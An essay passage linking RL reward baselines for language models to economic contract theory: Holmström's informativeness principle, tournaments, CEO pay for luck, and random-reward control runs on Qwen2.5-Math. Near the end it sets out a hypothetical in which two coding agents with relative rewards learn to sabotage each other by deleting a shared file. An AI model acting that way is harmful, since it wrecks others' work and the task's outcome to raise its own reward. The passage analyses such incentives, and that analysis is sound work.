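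The choice of models and tests matters as much. A method that beats its control only on Qwen may depend on behaviour specific to Qwen. Tests should be newer than the model's training data or consist of freshly generated problems. On an old test, correct rewards might bring out more memorised answers than random rewards do, and a control run with random rewards would not remove that extra gain.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones, so correct rewards added an estimated 7.7 points after the same amount of training. With 500 questions and the two scores treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, before allowing for differences between runs.

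These results don't show that information in the rewards produced only 7.7 of the 29.1 points, because the two kinds of training may fix the same questions in different ways. With correct rewards, the model at first wrote more code, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, while with random rewards it kept writing more code. If correct rewards could have fixed many of those questions without the extra code, the 7.7-point difference understates their value. A difference near zero would be just as ambiguous, because the test may be too easy or the training too short to separate the two runs.

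The other 21.4 points may still be a real improvement, even though the rewards were random. They are useful if the model now chooses better methods on new problems, but not if it only memorised answers. Telling these apart requires comparing the control run with the untrained model on problems that were in neither model's training data.

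## Executive pay

Economists were studying this problem a few years before Sutton proposed subtracting the average reward in 1984. A company's profit depends partly on how well its chief executive does her job, but also on oil prices, exchange rates and the state of the industry. If her pay depends on profit, it also depends on these outside forces, and the board has to decide whether to subtract their effect.

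### When a signal belongs in a contract

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) studies a principal, such as a company's shareholders, who pays an agent for work the principal can't see. The agent chooses an effort $a$, and both sides observe a result $x$ that depends on effort and chance. Paying for results motivates the agent but also exposes her to luck. If she is risk-averse, meaning she would accept lower average pay to make it steadier, she demands higher average pay for taking that risk. The best contract balances stronger motivation against this extra pay.

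Now suppose both sides can also observe a second signal, $y$. Holmström proved that adding $y$ to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if $y$ carries information about the agent's action beyond what $x$ already reveals. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ splits into

$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x;a).$$

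The action $a$ appears only in the second factor and $y$ only in the first, so once $x$ is known, $y$ provides no further information about $a$. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of burglary insurance. A homeowner's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. A break-in is therefore evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the best policy charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss.

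A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence over it. In an example from the 1979 paper, a repairman maintains a machine that can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If that part fails after 100 hours, his own parts have lasted at least that long, whereas a failure of one of his parts after 100 hours is some evidence against him. The best contract therefore pays him more in the first case, although the machine ran equally long in both.

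This seems to break an old accounting rule that managers should answer only for what they control. Holmström replies that a manager's results already reflect outside factors, so anything correlated with those factors can help remove their effect.

By the 1979 theorem, even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to obtain. The theorem doesn't quantify that value, and Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves to simple contracts, such as linear ones. His proof also considers only small changes in the agent's effort, which is a mathematical shortcut. Chaigneau and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, revisit the theorem's condition without this shortcut.

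Other managers' results are one such signal, and judging people against their peers is called relative performance evaluation. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition between agents is useful only as a way to extract information. When the same shock affects two managers, one manager's result helps to estimate how large the shock was. If their luck is unrelated, that result contains no information about the other manager's effort, and comparing the two only adds noise.

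### How much of a peer's result to subtract

Suppose each manager's output is her effort, plus a common shock with a variance of 4, plus private noise with a variance of 1. The board pays the first manager according to $x_1 - w\,x_2$, where $x_2$ is her peer's output and $w$ is a weight. For given efforts, the variance of this measure is

$$4(1-w)^2 + 1 + w^2.$$

It is smallest at $w = 0.8$.

| Weight on the peer | Common shock left in | Manager's own noise | Peer's noise added | Total variance |
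|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Plain subtraction removes the whole shock but adds all of the peer's noise. The best weight is the variance of the common shock divided by that variance plus the peer's noise variance, much as in the shrinkage baselines for maths questions. If the peer's private noise had a variance of 16, the best weight would be 0.2, and the total variance would be 4.2. Plain subtraction would give 17, far worse than ignoring the peer. So a noisy signal helps only if the contract gives it a small enough weight. With ten peers whose noise is as low as the first peer's, the board can subtract almost their whole average (the weight is 0.98), and the variance falls to 1.10.

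A less noisy measure lets the company offer stronger incentives. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, derive an approximate formula for the best piece rate, the amount a worker earns per extra unit of output:

$$r = \frac{V}{1 + s\,C''\sigma^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the value of a unit of output, $s$ is the worker's aversion to risk, $C''$ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $V$ is 1 and $s\,C''$ is 0.5, filtering out the shock, which cuts the variance from 5 to 1.8, raises the best rate from 0.29 to 0.53. The manager then keeps nearly twice as large a share of her extra output.

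### Tournaments

The main subject of Lazear and Rosen's paper is a cruder kind of comparison. Two workers compete, the one with the higher output gets a prize $W_1$, and the other gets $W_2$. The margin of victory doesn't matter. When the workers are equally able and don't mind risk, each chooses a level of effort $\mu$ at which

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1-W_2)\,g(0).$$

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, $g$ is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck, and $g(0)$ measures how likely a little more effort is to decide the contest. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap that produces the efficient level of effort is about $3.5\,\sigma V$, so a noisier contest needs a larger gap. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may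 triple on the day she becomes president. The prospect of that salary motivated her and her rivals for years beforehand, even though her skills didn't triple with the promotion.

A common shock affects both contestants equally, so it can't change who wins. With the variances above, the relevant noise variance is 2 in a tournament, the same as for plain subtraction, and 5 under a piece rate. Without the common shock, the tournament's variance would still be 2 but the piece rate's would fall to 1, so competing against a fixed standard would be better than competing against a rival.

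Workers who don't mind risk do equally well under a tournament or individual pay. For risk-averse workers, the tournament's all-or-nothing prizes are a drawback. In a numerical example without common shocks, workers with 100 units of other income preferred the tournament until the variance of luck reached about 3, while those with 25 preferred it only below 0.2. Nalebuff and Stiglitz showed in *Prizes and incentives* (1983) that relative pay is better than individual pay when uncertainty about the environment is large. Relative pay also adjusts automatically when conditions change for everyone, without a new contract.

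### Do boards filter out luck?

In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, Gibbons and Murphy (1990) concluded from data on 1,668 CEOs at 1,049 companies from 1974 to 1986 that boards do judge CEOs partly by comparison with other companies. For a given performance by her own company, a CEO got a smaller raise and was less likely to keep her job if the industry or the stock market had done well. Boards seemed to compare CEOs more with the whole market than with their industry. A company usually shares more of its luck with its industry, but no single CEO can do much to lower the market's performance, which is an advantage of using it for comparison.

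Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They began with the oil industry, where events such as Saudi Arabia's decision to raise production at the end of 1985 can move every company's profits. Their sample had 827 yearly observations from large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They used the oil price to predict each company's performance, then measured how pay responded to the predicted part. If boards filtered out the oil price completely, the response would be zero.

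| Improvement in performance | Rise in pay, whatever the cause | Rise in pay when oil prices caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting return up 1 percentage point | 0.82% | 2.15% |
| Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.38% | 0.35% |

The estimates in the last column are imprecise. The 95% range for shareholder wealth runs from 0.02% to 0.68%, so the oil data only narrowly rule out the possibility that boards remove all of luck's effect on pay, and are compatible with boards removing most of it. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore also studied 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991, using exchange rates and average industry performance as measures of luck. Pay again rose as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar.

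This is hard to reconcile with Gibbons and Murphy's finding, since both tests used industry performance, although the studies differ in companies, years and statistical method. In the worked example, the best weight of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the common shock in the manager's score, so imperfect peers can explain why pay responds a little to luck, but not why it responds as much to luck as to everything else.

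The pay measured in these tests also leaves out changes in the value of stock options that CEOs already hold. Companies rarely index options to the market, so the value of those options rises and falls with the market. Luck therefore probably affects a CEO's total wealth more than it affects her yearly pay.

### Who pays for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that many CEOs have gained control of the process that sets their pay, for instance by filling the board with supporters. The risk of attracting shareholders' attention restrains these CEOs, but shareholders watch less closely in good years, whatever made those years good. To support this explanation, they found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23–33%.

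Paying CEOs for luck may have more innocent explanations. When an industry booms, other companies may offer its CEOs more, so a board has to pay more to keep its own. A board may also tie pay to shocks so that the CEO anticipates and responds to them. Bertrand and Mullainathan answer that well-governed companies would then pay for luck too. But large shareholders choose which companies to invest in, and those companies may differ from others in more than their governance.

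The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers a better test because it affected some boards more than others. It led to a requirement that a majority of directors be independent. Paligorova's *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on CEO Pay for Luck* found that pay for luck then fell and pay for performance became stronger at companies whose boards had been weak. Companies whose boards were already strong showed no pay for luck.

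*The relative CEO to employee pay for luck* (Ning, Chen and Kuang, 2024) covers 1949 to 2020 and likewise finds that regulation in the 2000s reduced pay for luck among CEOs. It also finds pay for luck among median employees, though that result is less robust. Ordinary employees don't appoint directors, so captured boards can't be the whole explanation. Rising wages elsewhere in a booming industry would affect both groups.

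Executive pay in the energy industry still rises and falls with oil prices. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *As Luck Would Have It*, a 10% rise in oil prices raises pay by 2%, and pay is nearly as sensitive to oil prices as to other changes in a company's market value.

Researchers disagree more about whether boards treat good and bad luck differently. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's oil data, average pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five the price fell while pay rose. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, argued that executives generally gain from good luck without suffering from bad. This would be worse than ordinary pay for luck, because it would give a CEO a reason to seek exposure to luck. If a shock is equally likely to add 10 to a CEO's score or remove 10 from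 it, and the board corrects only for bad shocks, the score gains 5 on average. Doubling the company's exposure would raise that gain to 10.

Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 statistical specifications and concluded there is no such asymmetry. According to a summary from Drexel LeBow, Daniel's business school, the earlier results could be reproduced but didn't hold over a longer period or outside the largest companies. Ning and colleagues, however, do find an asymmetry in their much longer sample, and it is larger for CEOs than for employees. The negative result is hard to dismiss because it was tested with so many specifications, and the asymmetry is at best fragile.

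### Choosing the peers

Some companies' contracts tie the CEO's pay to how the company's total shareholder return (the rise in its share price plus dividends) compares with the returns of a chosen group of peers. Whoever chooses the group can then raise her pay by picking peers with low expected returns. If the group's expected return is 3 points too low, her expected score is 3 points too high every year.

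When pay rises in proportion to the score, those 3 points don't change her incentives, so shareholders pay more for the same work. When the contract offers a prize for beating the peers, her incentives also depend on how closely she and the peers are matched. In the tournament with a luck variance of 1 for each contestant, suppose one of them is ahead by 2 units. For both contestants, the chance that a little more effort decides the contest is then 37% of what it is between equals. An easy peer group can therefore raise the CEO's pay and weaken her incentive to work.

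Workers can also choose their peers, by choosing where to work. Gibbons and Murphy point out that relative pay gives workers a reason to apply for jobs with inept co-workers. In Lazear and Rosen's model, however, everyone wants to join the strongest group. A worker would prefer weak rivals if the prize were fixed, but stronger groups produce more, and competition between employers raises those groups' prizes by more than enough to offset the lower chance of winning. Employers in the model therefore need credentials or past results to keep weaker workers out.

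### Sabotage, collusion and oil wells

A manager who is paid according to the score $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is her output and $x_2$ is her peer's, gains whenever her peer does worse. Suppose an hour of her own work raises her output by 1, while an hour spent undermining the peer lowers his by 2. The work raises her score by 1 and the sabotage by 1.6. If she could give up 1 unit of her own output to help him produce 3 more, the company would gain 2 units, but her score would fall by 3.4.

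The two managers can also agree to work less. If both produce 1 unit less, each score falls by only 0.2, and under plain subtraction it doesn't fall at all. A tournament has the same weakness, because if both contestants slow down equally, each still wins half the time. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, which is more plausible for strangers than for colleagues. Holmström thinks that comparing people who work together is especially likely to harm cooperation and encourage collusion.

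He also advises against fully removing oil prices from the pay of oil executives, since this would distort investment and other decisions. Whether it would depends on how the board calculates the amount to subtract. Suppose the price of a barrel rises from \$50 to \$80, and a new well could produce oil at \$60. The company should drill, because it would earn \$20 on each barrel. If the board subtracts the \$30 price rise for every barrel the company produces, each barrel from the new well lowers the executive's score by \$10, so she leaves the oil in the ground. If the board instead subtracts \$30 for each barrel produced last year, her decision can't change the amount subtracted, and each barrel from the new well adds the full \$20 to her score.

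The second calculation can still leave her with risk if production changes a lot. A board might therefore filter out only part of the oil price's effect, even when it can observe the price exactly.

### When joint pay is better

The informativeness principle assumes that the principal knows what the agents can do and how likely each result is. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a principal employs two identical agents on separate tasks, with independent luck. She knows only some of the actions they could take, and judges each contract by the lowest profit it could give her. By this standard, a contract that pays an agent more when the other also succeeds can beat one that ignores the other agent's result, but a contract that pays more when the other fails can't.

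Suppose, for example, that a manager employs two agents. Hard work costs each agent 0.25 and always succeeds, and each success is worth 1 to the manager. If she pays 0.5 per success, a hard worker is left with 0.25. The worst option she could fail to anticipate takes no effort and succeeds slightly more than half the time, which leaves an agent with slightly more than 0.25. Both agents take it, and the manager's profit drops to about 0.25 per agent.

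If the manager instead pays each agent 0.5 only when both succeed, two hard workers still earn 0.5 each. In the worst case, the agents take the same effortless alternative and succeed together only about a quarter of the time, so she pays each of them 0.125 on average and keeps 0.375. The joint contract saves her money when the agents shirk, but it doesn't make them work harder in this case. A relative contract costs her more when they shirk, because it pays each agent more when the other fails, and agents who shirk fail more often.

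The result assumes that each agent's luck is independent. Kambhampati notes that if the agents' results are perfectly correlated given their actions, for instance through a shared demand shock, relative evaluation is best again. He also describes an earlier result by Dai and Toikka. If a manager can't rule out that one agent's action affects another's productivity, any contract that makes agents compete can leave the manager with nothing.

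### Managers and models

Luck is a problem for a manager and for a learning algorithm for different reasons. A manager dislikes risk, so filtering luck out of her pay lets the firm motivate her for less money. If she didn't mind risk, Lazear and Rosen's piece rate would work equally well with the common shock left in, because she knows how effort affects her average pay. A policy gradient method is also risk-neutral, since it maximises the average reward, but it has to estimate from noisy trials which actions raise that average. Lowering the variance of the reward from 5 to 1.8 would let it reach the same precision with roughly 36% of the trials, if its actions have small effects and gradient length is unrelated to reward.

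Holmström remarks that this makes the contract model odd, because the principal already knows which effort her contract will induce, yet the best contract rewards and punishes as if she were inferring that effort from the result. A training algorithm, by contrast, does make an inference from the result.

Under the informativeness principle, a pay contract can also use signals that a baseline cannot. A supervisor's report on how hard someone worked is direct evidence of effort, so it belongs in the contract. In training, a signal like this belongs in the reward, because a baseline must not depend on the action.

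Rewards, unlike pay, also cost no money. An easy peer group transfers wealth from shareholders to the CEO, whereas a baseline that is 3 points too low for every answer at worst adds noise. For the same reason, the savings from Kambhampati's joint contract have no counterpart in training.

A group baseline compares each answer with others the same model wrote separately, so no answer can make another worse. An answer's advantage is larger when the others score badly, but the algorithm holds the baseline fixed when it computes the update, so training doesn't push the model to make the others worse. If the algorithm instead trained the model to maximize the difference in reward between two of its own answers, accounting for its effect on both, the average difference would be zero for every policy and the model would have nothing to learn.

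An agent can gain by sabotaging another agent if its reward is its own score minus the other's. Suppose two coding agents share a machine, and each agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes minus the number the other's program passes. If the first agent deletes a shared file, it fails one more test and the other fails five more, so its reward rises by 4. A manager can see such an incentive by reading her contract, but an agent may have to find it by trial and error. Once it has, the update makes the sabotage more likely, and a better baseline won't help, because the incentive is in the reward itself. If the agents ran on separate machines and couldn't affect each other, the other's score would be a harmless baseline.

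Reward models, like tournaments, rely on comparisons. Lazear and Rosen argue that employers use contests partly because it can be easier to see who did better than to measure how well each person did. Developers ask annotators to compare answers for much the same reason. In both cases, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides, so anything they share cancels out. In a tournament this is the common shock, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the prompt's offset. If the difference in luck follows a logistic distribution, Lazear and Rosen's formula for the chance of winning is the Bradley–Terry formula.

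Once a reward model has been trained on the comparisons, ordinary training on its numerical scores is closer to a piece rate, because a much higher score brings a larger reward than a slightly higher one. Methods that reward an answer's rank within a group make training a tournament again, because the size of the margin no longer affects the reward.

Rewarding the predicted chance of beating a stored reference answer falls between a tournament and a fixed standard. As in a tournament between unequal contestants, the incentive weakens once the policy is well ahead. But there is no rival who could try harder, collude or be sabotaged, which makes the reference more like one of Lazear and Rosen's fixed standards. It also avoids a drawback of fixed standards in a workplace, which don't move with the common shock, because the reference answer shares the prompt's offset.
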